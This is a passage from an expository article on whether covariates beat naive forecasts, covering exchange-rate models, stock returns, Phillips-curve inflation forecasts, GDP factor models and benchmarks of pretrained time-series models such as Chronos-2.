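$$x_t - x_{t-1} = \phi\,(x_{t-1}-x_{t-2}) + \varepsilon_t$$

The change in the exchange rate is then

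$$s_t - s_{t-1} = \frac{\phi(1-b)}{1-b\phi}\,(x_{t-1}-x_{t-2}) + \frac{1}{1-b\phi}\,\varepsilon_t$$

A forecaster can predict only the first term, which shrinks to zero as $b$ approaches 1. With $\phi = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, its coefficient is 0.09, while the coefficient on the unpredictable shock is 1.82. The predictable part accounts for 0.33% of the variance.

Estimating the first coefficient adds about $1/T$ to the error variance, as for any covariate. The correct model therefore needs about 300 quarters of data, or 75 years, before its expected MSFE is as low as the naive forecast's. The required sample depends strongly on $b$:

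| Discount factor $b$ | Predictable share of next quarter's change | Quarters of data needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.33% | 300 |
| 0.95 | 0.08% | 1,200 |

Engel and colleagues consider 0.9 a conservatively low value for quarterly data. Assuming a persistence of 0.5 favors the forecaster, because the highest persistence they found between the United States and the other large rich economies was 0.41.

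They apply the same reasoning to Dornbusch's overshooting model, in which prices adjust slowly. An increase in the money supply makes the currency fall below its new long-run level and then partly recover, so its later path is predictable in principle. With plausible parameter values, the predictable share of the variance is only 1.2% one quarter ahead, peaks at 2.7% after six quarters, and is 1.8% after sixteen. At one quarter ahead, it would take about 20 years of data for the gain in accuracy to offset the error added by estimating one coefficient.

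Cointegration guarantees some predictability, but it may be very small. Hong Kong keeps its currency between 7.75 and 7.85 to the US dollar, so the two currencies' values in yen are cointegrated, and past values must help to predict at least one of them. But the band is only 1.3% wide, which is small next to the 3.7% root MSFE of the naive one-month-ahead forecast of the dollar–yen rate in Meese and Rogoff's test.

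The theorem does not apply when a stationary influence, such as the extra return investors demand for holding a risky currency, has a large enough effect on the exchange rate. The rate can then be more predictable. Economists disagree about how this risk premium behaves.

### Is beating the random walk too strong a criterion?

Engel and colleagues conclude that comparison with a random walk is an unreliable test of exchange-rate models, because a correct model would often fail it. They suggest other tests. For example, if exchange rates reflect expectations, they should help to predict economic conditions, and Engel and colleagues find that they do. Using surveys of professional forecasters, they also find that the dollar rises when expected growth and inflation are higher in the United States than in other countries. They acknowledge that failing to beat the random walk is not evidence for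 a model either, since any bad model can fail to beat it.

Kenneth Rogoff accepted only part of this defence. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, replied that discounting might explain why the models forecast badly, but not why they fitted badly with the covariates' realised values. The simple example supports this reply. The formula for the change in the exchange rate contains the new shock $\varepsilon_t$, and a forecaster who knows the realised $x_t$ can work out that shock. With $\phi = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, the formula becomes

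$$s_t - s_{t-1} = \frac{(x_t-x_{t-1}) - 0.45\,(x_{t-1}-x_{t-2})}{0.55}$$

The forecaster would then make no error. In practice some conditions are unobserved, but the interest rates in Meese and Rogoff's equation already reflect expectations about the future. Rogoff therefore attributes the poor fit to unstable parameters, a wrong equation or some similar problem.

Engel and colleagues also dispute the value of a test with realised covariates, because algebra can change its result. Suppose $s = x + u$. The same model can be written as

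$$s = \tfrac{2}{3}\,s + \tfrac{1}{3}\,x + \tfrac{1}{3}\,u$$

If the researcher treats everything except $u$ as a known covariate, the error is now a third as large. In a more realistic version, the forward rate, which is the price agreed today for exchanging currencies later, replaces the interest-rate difference and divides the error variance by 121. Rogoff considers the problem easy to avoid. He is right about this example, because the forward rate nearly equals the current exchange rate, so using it amounts to explaining the target with itself.

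Their other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that realised values need not improve a forecast if they are correlated with something the model omits. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates whenever investors lose confidence in its currency. High interest rates then coincide with a weak currency, even if each increase makes the currency stronger than it would otherwise have been. A model that includes the correct effect of interest rates but omits investor confidence would predict that the currency would rise just when it was falling.

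Covariates fit some currencies better. Rogoff cites Chen and Rogoff's 2003 finding that the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars move with the world prices of the commodities those countries export, even out of sample. As in the original test, this fit uses the realised values of the covariates, so a forecaster who uses the link still has to predict commodity prices.

The criterion is therefore too strict for deciding whether an economic theory is true, but it is still the right one for forecasting. A company budgeting for next year's exchange rate gains nothing from a correct theory whose forecasts are less accurate than using today's rate as the forecast.

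### Horizons of several years

In their companion study, Meese and Rogoff found early signs that covariates matter more at long horizons. In a vector autoregression for the dollar and the mark, the exchange rate's own shocks accounted for 79 to 94% of the forecast-error variance one month ahead, depending on the order of the variables. At 36 months, their share was 48 to 60%. Rogoff later recalled that the models with imposed coefficients also appeared to beat the random walk at horizons beyond two years. But the data covered only about eight years of floating rates, which is fewer than three separate three-year periods.

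Later researchers obtained more evidence by pooling countries. A panel model estimates one common coefficient from many currencies, which reduces estimation error. In the example with $b = 0.9$, a panel of ten currencies that moved independently would break even with 30 quarters of data each, instead of 300. Dollar exchange rates share many shocks, so ten of them contain much less information than ten independent series.

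Engel and colleagues used this approach to forecast exchange rates up to 16 quarters ahead. Their covariate was the gap between the exchange rate and the level implied by economic conditions, as in the cointegrated models of coffee prices. At long horizons, their models were consistently more accurate than the no-change forecast. This result agrees with Mark and Sul's earlier panel study, and a small stationary risk premium could reconcile it with the near-random-walk theorem.

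The forecasting success of exchange-rate models is still less secure than it sounds. Engel and colleagues warn that it may prove fleeting, as good fits in this field have before. Rogoff notes that the models did much less well against the simple random walk than against one with an estimated trend, the baseline in Mark and Sul's study. In some cases the Clark–West test indicated predictive content even though the model's error was larger than the random walk's.

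### A better fit since the 1990s

Models of the dollar now explain monthly movements much better than they did in the 1970s. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, regress the monthly change in each exchange rate on changes in the two countries' real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation), both inflation rates and the US trade balance. They also include last month's exchange rate adjusted for price levels, a measure of global financial risk, and the extra value investors place on easily traded US government bonds.

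From January 1999 to August 2023, these covariates explained 25 to 30% of the variance in monthly changes for the euro, the pound, the Swedish krona, the Norwegian krone and the New Zealand dollar, and about 40% for the Canadian and Australian dollars. Engel and Wu also estimated the model over successive 20-year windows starting in 1973. The model fit the early windows poorly, and many coefficients were insignificant and some had the wrong sign. The fit improved almost continuously in later windows.

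Engel and Wu also add up the fitted monthly changes and compare the resulting path with the actual exchange rate. The correlations range from 0.83 for the euro to 0.92 for the Canadian and New Zealand dollars. This is weaker evidence than the monthly results, because least squares with a constant makes the fitted changes add up to the same total as the actual ones. Accumulated series also tend to correlate even when they are unrelated, as Granger and Newbold's random walks did.

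The early failures and later success also hold outside the estimation sample. Engel and Wu repeated Meese and Rogoff's exercise with coefficients estimated on the previous 20 years and found strongly significant Clark–West statistics in the later period. The exercise is still not a forecast, because most of the covariates come from the month being explained, and changes in interest rates and financial risk are hard to predict. An explained share of 30% would mean a relative MSFE of 0.70 for someone who knew that month's covariates in advance, but possibly close to 1 for someone who had to forecast them.

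The choice of covariates also benefited from hindsight. Much of the research linking the dollar to financial risk appeared after 2000, so a forecaster at the start of the later period would not have known to include exactly these measures. But the risk measures do not account for the whole improvement. Engel and Wu find that monetary and other variables contribute about equally.

Their explanation is a structural break in monetary policy. Under inflation targeting, a central bank raises interest rates by more than inflation rises, so real interest rates go up. News of high inflation then makes people expect tighter policy, and the currency strengthens. If the bank instead raises rates by less than inflation rises, real interest rates fall when expected inflation rises. The lower real rates stimulate spending, which can cause the inflation people expected. Beliefs unrelated to the covariates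 can then move the exchange rate, so the model fits badly.

On this account, the break changed the covariates' effects as well as their averages. Suppose one extra percentage point of US inflation used to weaken the dollar by 0.5% and later strengthened it by 0.5%. An estimate that used equal amounts of data from the two periods would be about zero, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that inflation did not matter. An estimate from the old data alone would have the wrong sign for the later period, and forecasts that used it would be worse than forecasts that left inflation out.

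Engel and Wu present the explanation tentatively. It fits the timing, but other things changed over the same decades, including the structure of financial markets. The yen and the Swiss franc also need separate treatment. Engel and Wu point out that Japan and Switzerland had long periods of falling prices, that their central banks intervened heavily in currency markets, and that investors buy both currencies in crises.

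Exchange rates provide evidence that both unstable relationships and a lack of information limit how much covariates improve forecasts. Realised covariates fit exchange rates poorly in the 1970s, but similar ones later fit well, which suggests that the relationships changed. Even where the relationships are now stable, most of the relevant news reaches the forecaster and the market at the same time.

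### Stock returns

Share prices also depend on expectations. If a covariate reliably predicted a high return next month, investors would buy today and raise the price until most of the extra return had disappeared. Some predictability could remain because investors are compensated for risk that varies over time, but it should be small.

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested whether 29 covariates proposed since 2008, and 17 older ones, still predicted the equity premium, which is the return on shares above that on safe assets. They used data up to the end of 2021, and their baseline was the premium's historical mean. More than a third of the 29 newer covariates no longer had a significant relationship with returns even within the full sample. Of the rest, about half did badly out of sample. Only a few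 did reasonably well on both tests.

The in-sample failures are striking because the data included the years in which the original researchers found each relationship. But a fairly short period of poor performance can make a relationship statistically insignificant. Suppose a covariate had a t-ratio of 2.0 over 40 years and no relationship with returns in the next 15. Its t-ratio over all 55 years would be about $2.0 \times \sqrt{40/55} = 1.7$, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. The lower t-ratio alone doesn't show whether the original result was luck or a real effect that ended, perhaps because investors learned about it.

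The covariates that passed need the same caution, because a 5% test would pick out two or three of the 46 on average even if none had any predictive value.

Out-of-sample failures are even harder to interpret because the possible gains are small. Suppose a covariate explains 0.5% of the variance in monthly returns. A forecaster needs about 200 months of data to estimate its coefficient well enough that adding the covariate doesn't make forecasts worse on average. Even a forecaster who already knew the coefficient would need about 250 years of monthly forecasts for the average Diebold–Mariano statistic to reach 1.96, and about 45 years for the average Clark–West statistic to reach its lower cut-off of 1.645.

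An insignificant result over a few decades therefore means that the evidence is too weak to choose the covariate over the historical mean with any confidence. The covariate may still contain information, and its effect may not have changed.

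## Have covariates beaten simple baselines for inflation and output?

For US inflation, models that use unemployment beat simple baselines in the 1970s and early 1980s but have done so only occasionally since, mainly when unemployment was far from its usual level. For US output, covariate models did worse than an AR(1) in the calm years before 2007, but some beat it during the financial crisis. Both results depend strongly on the choice of baseline and test period.

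### The Phillips curve as a forecasting model

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found, in almost a century of British data, that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001) gives the usual explanation. When few people are out of work, employers have to offer higher wages, which raises costs and spending and so pushes up prices. US inflation followed the same pattern in the 1960s. But from 1970 to 1999, unemployment had almost no correlation with inflation over the following year.

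Milton Friedman, Edmund Phelps and others had argued that workers and employers care about wages after inflation, so the relationship changes when people expect prices to rise faster. Economists therefore adopted a version in which unemployment predicts the change in inflation:

$$\pi_{t+4} - \pi_t = -b\,(u_t-\bar u) + \varepsilon_{t+4}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is inflation over the past four quarters, $u_t$ is the unemployment rate, and $\bar u$ is the natural rate, the level of unemployment at which inflation stays steady. Setting $b$ to zero gives the naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. Practical versions add earlier values of inflation and unemployment. Robert Gordon's "triangle" model also includes food, energy and import prices, which the forecaster must also predict.

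In data for 1960 to 1983, inflation was steady when unemployment was about 6%, and unemployment of 4% implied a rise in inflation of about 1 percentage point over the following year. In data for 1984 to 1999, the same 4% rate implied a rise of only about a quarter of a point. A forecaster who still used the earlier relationship when unemployment was 4% would have predicted inflation about three-quarters of a point too high.

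### Atkeson and Ohanian's test

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, found that none of three sets of forecasts was more accurate than the four-quarter naive forecast from 1984 onwards. The forecasts came from the textbook Phillips curve, from models that added past inflation and used either unemployment or an index of 85 measures of economic activity, and from Federal Reserve staff. They predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin toss.

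According to Clement, the textbook model's error was 88% larger than the naive forecast's. The activity index did at least 4% worse, and the unemployment version did about equally well. The Federal Reserve's error was 1% larger than the naive forecast's between 1984 and 1996. Stock and Watson count 264 versions of the models with lags, whose root MSFEs ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times the naive forecast's. The best version therefore lowered the MSFE by about 2%, and the worst nearly quadrupled it.

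Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should stop looking for a better forecasting model based on the Phillips curve.

### How far the result depends on the sample and the baseline

Several replies confirmed the finding for the years after 1984 but not for earlier ones. Stock and Watson's survey reports that Christopher Sims found the naive forecast did badly from 1979 to 1983. Fisher, Liu and Zhou found Phillips curve models more accurate from 1977 to 1984, and also from 1993 to 2000 for one measure of consumer prices. Their models using the activity index correctly predicted the direction of change 60 to 70% of the time.

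Short samples make these differences hard to interpret. Stock and Watson point out that 1990 to 2003 contains only 14 separate four-quarter periods. Clark and McCracken calculated that much of the poor performance of Phillips curve forecasts in those years could be due to chance, even if the Phillips curve was stable. Rossi and Sekhposyan, by contrast, found that its predictive ability fell sharply after 1984.

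To make the evidence comparable, Stock and Watson ran 192 forecasting procedures on five measures of US inflation. Their benchmark was the univariate model that splits inflation into a random-walk trend and temporary noise. The table gives results for forecasts of consumer price inflation one year ahead. The last three rows show each method's root MSFE divided by the benchmark's.

| | 1968–76 | 1977–84 | 1985–92 | 1993–2000 | 2001–07 |
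|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's root MSFE (percentage points) | 1.99 | 2.35 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| Autoregression in changes | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Four-quarter naive forecast | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Model with unemployment | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.36 |

The unemployment model was the most accurate of the four until 1992, but then became much less accurate than the benchmark. The later losses were large in absolute as well as percentage terms. The model's squared error was about 0.85 squared percentage points lower than the benchmark's in 1977–84 and about 0.94 higher in 2001–07.

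The last column also shows how a weak baseline can make a covariate look useful. From 2001 to 2007, the unemployment model's error was 36% larger than the benchmark's but slightly smaller than the autoregression's. Stock and Watson think weak autoregressive baselines explain several published gains from models with many covariates.

Models based on output, employment or other measures of activity forecast well when the unemployment model did and usually forecast badly when it did, so switching covariates did not solve the problem. Averaging the forecasts generally improved on the individual models but not on the benchmark after 1993. Nonlinear models, which let the effect of unemployment vary with its level, fitted past data better but did not forecast better.

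### When unemployment helps

Stock and Watson then examined how the models' accuracy varied with the unemployment gap, the difference between unemployment and its natural rate. Phillips curve models improved substantially on the univariate benchmark when the gap was more than 1.5 percentage points in either direction, but did worse when unemployment was near its natural rate. This agrees with the earlier finding that leaving out a relevant covariate harms forecasts most when the covariate moves far from its usual level.

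In the equation for the change in inflation, an error of $e$ points in the estimated natural rate makes the inflation forecast wrong by $b\,e$. The naive forecast omits the gap between unemployment and the natural rate, so it is wrong by $b\,(u_t-\bar u)$. Including unemployment therefore improves the forecast only if the gap is larger than the error in the estimated natural rate, and makes it worse if the gap is smaller.

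Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and the estimate of the natural rate is one point too high. This adds 0.25 to the squared error of the Phillips curve forecast, whatever the gap. Ignoring unemployment adds only 0.06 when the gap is half a point, but 1 when it is two points. An error of one point is quite plausible, because Stock and Watson (2012) report in *Inflation Forecasting* that confidence intervals for the natural rate typically extend more than a point either side of the estimate.

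The natural rate can also shift, which moves the constant in the equation. Brayton, Roberts and Williams blamed such a shift for the model's instability in the 1990s and found no change in the effect of unemployment. Atkeson and Ohanian's data suggest that the effect of unemployment weakened. The two explanations are hard to separate. At 4% unemployment, an equation with $b = 0.5$ and a natural rate of 6% predicts that inflation will rise by 1 point. It predicts a rise of 0.25 points if the natural rate falls to 4.5%, or if $b$ falls to 0.125. Intercept correction would help in either case while unemployment stayed at 4%, but if $b$ had fallen, the corrected model would still overstate the effect of the next change in unemployment.

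The 1.5-point rule is harder to apply in practice because Stock and Watson measured the gap using data from later years. A forecaster at the time would have had a less reliable estimate of the gap.

Across six US recessions since 1960, inflation had fallen by an average of 0.37 percentage points for each extra point of unemployment by the time unemployment peaked. If a forecaster knew that unemployment was about to rise by two points, this average would justify lowering the inflation forecast by about 0.7 points. Stock and Watson suspect that most practical forecasters would do something similar, even though, based on the formal tests, they should ignore the news. But the average leaves out the recession that began in 1973, when an oil shock initially pushed inflation up. Inflation also fell less after 2001 and 2007 than in earlier recessions, perhaps because people had come to trust central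 banks to keep it steady.

### The inflation surge of 2021

The pandemic severely tested the idea that unemployment is most informative about inflation at extreme values. The standard equation implied that inflation would fall after US unemployment jumped in April 2020, but a year later consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of about 7.5%.

*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares forecasts for 2021, when monthly inflation averaged 6.93% at an annual rate. Professional forecasters' predictions issued during the year averaged 3.89%, and those of Federal Reserve policymakers averaged 3.83%. The policymakers forecast a different price index, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Both groups kept revising their forecasts as new data arrived, so forecasts made before the year began would have missed by more. Most professionals reacted late in 2021, although surveys had nearly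 always beaten the best univariate model between 1985 and 2002, and Ang, Bekaert and Wei had suggested that professionals might recognise structural change faster than statistical models do.

A univariate model did no better. Stevanović fitted an ARMA(1,1) to the full sample and forecast all of 2021 from December 2020. The forecast was about 3.5%, because decades of low and stable inflation dominated the estimates. Refitting the same model to data from 1973 to 1980 brought the forecast much closer to actual inflation, and adding the model's forecast errors from 1978 and 1979 gave 6.83%.

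Stevanović argues that a forecaster could have seen the resemblance to the 1970s, since supply chains were under severe pressure, commodity prices were rising and interest rates were low. But the choice of the 1970s benefits from hindsight. The correction added over 3 points to the forecast, so it would have caused an error of that size if inflation had stayed near 3.5%. The method also improved forecasts of eight other US price indices, but these all cover the same year, so they are not independent tests.

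*Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) suggests almost the reverse for models of inflation in normal times, which may need to exclude 2021–23 or at least allow for its greater volatility. The two recommendations are compatible if the forecaster knows which kind of period is coming, but the difficulty in 2021 was recognising it in advance.

Household expectations may be a more useful covariate than unemployment in such periods. Stevanović cites work by Reis in which a Phillips curve with household expectations predicted inflation well from 2021 to 2024, using information updated each period. In February 2021, Americans over 60 expected 4% inflation over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3%. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6%. Older people had expected about half a point more inflation even before 2020, so part of the gap between the groups was not foresight.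 By June, monthly inflation had also been above 6% at an annual rate for four months, so some of the later rise in expectations may have followed the data.

### Forecasts across the surge

Agyekum and Obese tested models on forecast origins both before and after the surge. Their Phillips curve beat the naive forecast only at the twelve-month horizon. Comparing it with their AR(1) shows how much of that gain came from unemployment. The table gives MSFEs relative to the naive forecast, using data available at the time. The nine predictors include inflation, unemployment, payrolls, output and an interest-rate spread.

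| Relative MSFE | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| Phillips curve | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Linear regression on nine predictors | 1.44 | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Gradient boosting on nine predictors | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

At the twelve-month horizon, the AR(1) alone achieves about 12 of the Phillips curve's 18 percentage points of improvement. Adding unemployment to the AR(1) lowers its MSFE by 8% at that horizon but raises it by 2 to 3% at three and six months.

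With revised data, the linear regression would have appeared to beat the naive forecast by 31% at twelve months, but with the original data it was 3% worse. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of revisions, because the recorded revisions to annual GDP growth have a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, which looks more like the result of a change of base year than of ordinary corrections to growth rates.

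Gradient boosting had by far the lowest error at six and twelve months. Its MSFE at twelve months was less than half the Phillips curve's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). At six months the p-value was 0.10. Errors rose sharply in 2021 for every model that Agyekum and Obese tracked over time, so this one episode strongly influences the averages. The 204 twelve-month forecasts also span only about 17 separate years.

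The boosting model's gain may not have come from covariates, because the model also used past inflation and could fit nonlinear patterns. In a related tree model forecasting three months ahead, current inflation moved the forecast by an average of 0.83 points, compared with 0.11 for the unemployment rate. A fairer test of the covariates would compare the full boosting model with one that uses only past inflation.

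Annual inflation peaked at 8.98% during the surge. Three months earlier, the naive method had forecast 8.56%, the Phillips curve 8.24% and gradient boosting 7.91%. But a comparison at the peak favours whichever method gives the highest forecast. Once inflation started falling, the naive method was at a disadvantage because it could not predict a fall.

The naive forecast has also been hard to beat at short horizons in India. In *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), the naive forecast had a root MSFE of 0.94 one quarter ahead, compared with 1.05 for the best machine-learning version of the Phillips curve.

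### Output before and during the financial crisis

Forecasters of output can combine a large number of covariates into a few factors, which are weighted averages that capture how the series move together. Castle, Clements and Hendry, in *Forecasting by factors, by variables, by both or neither?*, compared factors with individual variables as predictors of US GDP, using 109 other economic series. They used an automatic search to select from the variables, the factors or both, and also tried including the first four factors without a search.

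The table gives root MSFEs for quarterly GDP growth, in percentage points. The naive forecast here repeats the latest growth rate.

| | 2000–06: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 2007–11: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Naive | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| First four factors | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
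| Selected factors | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| Selected variables | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.86 | 1.12 | 1.19 |

Before the crisis, no covariate model beat the AR(1) at any horizon. From 2007, forecasts using the first four factors had errors 12 to 16% smaller than the AR(1)'s. As with unemployment and inflation, covariates reduced errors when the economy was far from normal and increased them otherwise. However, the naive forecast was the most accurate one quarter ahead during the crisis.

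Castle and colleagues conclude that factor models are most useful for estimating the current quarter or forecasting the next one, and that their relative performance declines at longer horizons. The evidence for this is weak. From 2007 onwards, selected factors forecast better than selected variables one quarter ahead and worse at four and eight quarters, but before 2007 the variables did better at every horizon. During the crisis, the performance of the first four factors relative to the AR(1) did not worsen at longer horizons.

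A single covariate also explains much of the variables' poor result one quarter ahead. The search had selected a measure based on the monetary base (currency plus banks' reserves at the central bank). As the Federal Reserve responded to the crisis, the base doubled from \$863 billion to \$1,724 billion in a year, and the forecasts went badly wrong. A covariate can cause such errors when it shifts and its old relationship with the target no longer holds. Castle and colleagues note that a human forecaster would probably have intervened.

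Forecasts of the level of GDP need more protection against breaks than forecasts of growth, because errors in growth accumulate. If a model predicts growth 0.5 percentage points too high every quarter, its forecast of the level is about 4% too high after two years. From 2007 to 2011, the AR(1)'s root MSFE for the level eight quarters ahead was 7.1%, compared with 5.7% for the naive growth forecast and 4.3% for the forecast using the first four factors.

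Intercept correction roughly halved the covariate models' errors for the level of GDP in this period, a larger effect than the choice between factors and variables. It made much less difference to the growth forecasts. The reported averages for the covariate models seem to include corrected versions, while the AR(1) had no correction, so some of the factors' apparent advantage in forecasting the level may come from the correction. The 18 quarters from 2007 also contain only two non-overlapping eight-quarter periods.

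## What do tests across energy, retail, medicine and armed conflict show?

Covariates have helped most in energy and retail, where forecasters often know a covariate's future values. In tests on simulated tumours, hospital patients and rivers, forecast errors grew when a covariate took values outside its past range. In a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, most models did worse than the no-change forecast.

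### Pretrained models that take covariates

Much of the recent evidence comes from pretrained forecasting models. Developers train such a model once, on a very large collection of series, and users then apply it to new series without refitting it. Most of these models use only the target's own past. Chronos-2, an Amazon model with 120 million parameters, also takes covariates. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, describe how it works:

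1. The model rescales the target and each covariate by its own past mean and standard deviation, and compresses extreme values.
2. It cuts every series into short stretches. For the period to be forecast, the input contains the actual numbers for covariates that the user knows in advance, and blanks for the target and the other covariates.
3. Its layers alternate between combining information across time within one series and combining information across series at the same time.
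4. It outputs 21 quantiles for each future period. The 10% quantile, for example, is a value that the outcome should fall below one time in ten.

During training, the model learned to infer from a series' history how the target responds to a covariate, so it does not estimate a coefficient $\beta$ by least squares. For the port museum, a user would supply past attendance, past ship counts and the berth schedule, and the model would estimate from the history how many visitors a ship tends to bring. Real data sets with informative covariates are scarce, so Ansari and colleagues trained this ability entirely on artificial series whose links to one another were sometimes immediate and sometimes delayed.

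A pretrained model spares the user from fitting a new model for each series, but a short or noisy history still provides little evidence of a covariate's effect. Adding a covariate can therefore worsen a pretrained model's forecasts too.

### The average gain from covariates

Of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, 42 have covariates that change over time. Shchur and colleagues ran two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, on these tasks with and without the covariates. TabPFN-TS is an adaptation of a tabular-data model to time series. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) did the same with their own model, t0-alpha, and separated the 30 tasks with covariates whose future values are known from the 12 where only past values are available.

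The skill scores below measure improvement over the seasonal naive forecast. They use a loss that scores nine quantiles of each forecast instead of a single number. The last column shows the reduction in loss from adding covariates, calculated from the two scores.

| Model and tasks | Skill without covariates | Skill with covariates | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, all 42 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
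| TabPFN-TS, all 42 | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |
| t0-alpha, 30 with known future covariates | 36.7% | 43.0% | 10% |
| t0-alpha, 12 with past-only covariates | 32.9% | 35.6% | 4% |

Adding covariates cut Chronos-2's loss from 59.1% to 53.0% of the seasonal naive forecast's loss, so most of its advantage over that baseline came from making better use of the target's own past. TabPFN-TS received only the covariates with known future values, so its whole gain must come from the 30 tasks that have them. On those tasks alone, its loss would have fallen by about 17%.

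Chronos-2 and fev-bench share their lead authors, so the t0 result is a useful check because it comes from a separate team and a different model. The gain was about the same size, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 10.9 points of skill across the 30 tasks. The average gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The plain naive forecast did badly on these data, many of which have daily, weekly or yearly cycles. Across all 100 tasks, its quantile loss was 45% larger than the seasonal naive forecast's, and its scaled absolute error was 17% larger. Chronos-2's overall skill score of 47% against the seasonal naive forecast would be about 64% against the plain naive forecast.

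Meyer and colleagues also compiled the scores of other pretrained models in September 2026. Google's TimesFM-3.0, which takes covariates, had the highest score on the 42 tasks, 48.2%, ahead of Chronos-2. The t0-beta model, a larger successor to t0-alpha, scored 46.2%. TiRex, one of the best models that ignore covariates, scored 38.7%. It trailed Chronos-2 by 8.3 points on these tasks but by only 4.7 points over all 100.

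A strong univariate model can still make up for missing covariates. The two t0-alpha rows combine to a skill score of about 41% with covariates, about the same as Chronos-2 without them.

### Which covariates did forecasters know in advance?

The covariates that fev-bench treats as known in advance include promotions, prices and holidays for shops, temperatures for electricity demand, and official forecasts of load and generation for electricity prices. The past-only covariates include sensor readings from wind turbines and the number of transactions in a shop.

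Some of the known covariates would not have been available to a real forecaster. One task is to forecast air quality for the next 28 days, and the model receives the actual weather for all 28. No weather forecast is accurate that far ahead, so this is an ex-post test. Other tasks supply a week of weather for forecasting electricity demand. The average gain on the 30 tasks therefore probably overstates what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

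The electricity price tasks are more realistic because their covariates are forecasts. In Germany, the grid operator publishes forecasts of the next day's demand, solar generation and wind generation. Using these forecasts reduced t0-alpha's loss on German day-ahead prices by 51%. For daily sales at Rossmann, a drugstore chain, using planned promotions, holidays and opening days reduced the model's loss by 43%.

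Meyer and colleagues found that covariates made forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks with known future covariates, by up to 15% for an electricity series with weather covariates. On weekly and monthly sales at Walmart, eight covariates for prices, events and food-stamp days changed the loss by less than 2%. But t0-alpha had been trained on data that overlapped with the Walmart series, so the comparison may not show what the covariates would add on sales data the model had not seen.

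Meyer and colleagues also tested whether the model used the timing of the covariates, by shifting the grid operator's forecasts in time in the German price task. A 16-hour shift roughly doubled the loss, which cancelled nearly all of the gain from the covariates. When they shuffled the hours instead, the price forecasts were still better than with no covariates, probably because the shuffled values still indicated whether demand and generation would be high or low overall.

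Pretraining also creates a new kind of leakage. Public data used to train a model in 2025 may include the outcomes in a test that covers 2020. Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report any overlap and replace the affected scores with those of an older model. None was reported for Chronos-2 or TabPFN-TS. This rule depends on honest reporting, and it does not cover indirect leakage, in which a model learns about an event such as the pandemic from other series of the same period.

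### Covariates outside their past range

A forecaster often needs a covariate most when it is about to do something new. A shop that has never discounted by more than 20% may want to know what a 40% discount would do. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, tested six pretrained models on 88,476 series, some with familiar future covariates and some with new ones. The models received the covariates' future values in every case. The series came from four sources:

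- a simulator of tumour growth under radiotherapy and chemotherapy
- river flow in eastern Germany, with the flow at gauges upstream as the covariate
- the blood pressure of intensive-care patients, with ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure as covariates
- simulated outcomes for intensive-care patients under artificial treatments

Error was higher with new covariate values than with familiar ones in 52 of 54 comparisons, each using the same model and data source. The table gives the lowest and highest scaled error among the six models.

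| Target (steps forecast) | Familiar values | Values outside the past range | Switch to a new treatment | First treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour volume (10) | 0.53–1.06 | 0.68–1.29 | 1.80–2.16 | 23.1–30.8 |
| River flow (20) | 1.06–1.53 | 1.90–3.07 (moderate), 5.41–9.56 (extreme) | – | – |
| Blood pressure (10) | 0.53–1.06 | – | 0.65–1.23 | 0.82–1.42 |
| Simulated outcome (10) | 1.14–1.69 | – | 1.27–1.69 | 2.55–2.88 |

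"Extreme" means that the upstream flow went beyond its past range by at least the width of that range.

It is tempting to read any value above 1 as a loss to the naive forecast, but the measure does not support this. Apart from a small constant, it is

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average squared error over all forecast steps}}{\text{average squared one-step change in the past}}}$$

The denominator is the naive forecast's MSFE one step ahead, while the numerator covers 10 or 20 steps. If the target is a random walk, the naive forecast's squared error grows in proportion to the horizon. Its average over 10 steps is 5.5 times the one-step value, so the naive forecast would score $\sqrt{5.5}$, or about 2.3. Over 20 steps it would score about 3.2, and all six models did better than that on rivers with moderately unusual flow upstream. The right threshold is 1 only if the target is independent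 noise around a fixed mean, because the naive forecast then scores about 1 at any horizon.

The scaled error's denominator also comes from before the change. An untreated tumour grows slowly, so its past one-step changes are probably small. When treatment starts, the tumour can shrink quickly, and almost any forecast, including a naive one, would then have a large scaled error. Pan and colleagues also had no matching group of tumours that stayed untreated, so the jump from about 0.5 to more than 23 partly reflects differences between the kinds of series compared.

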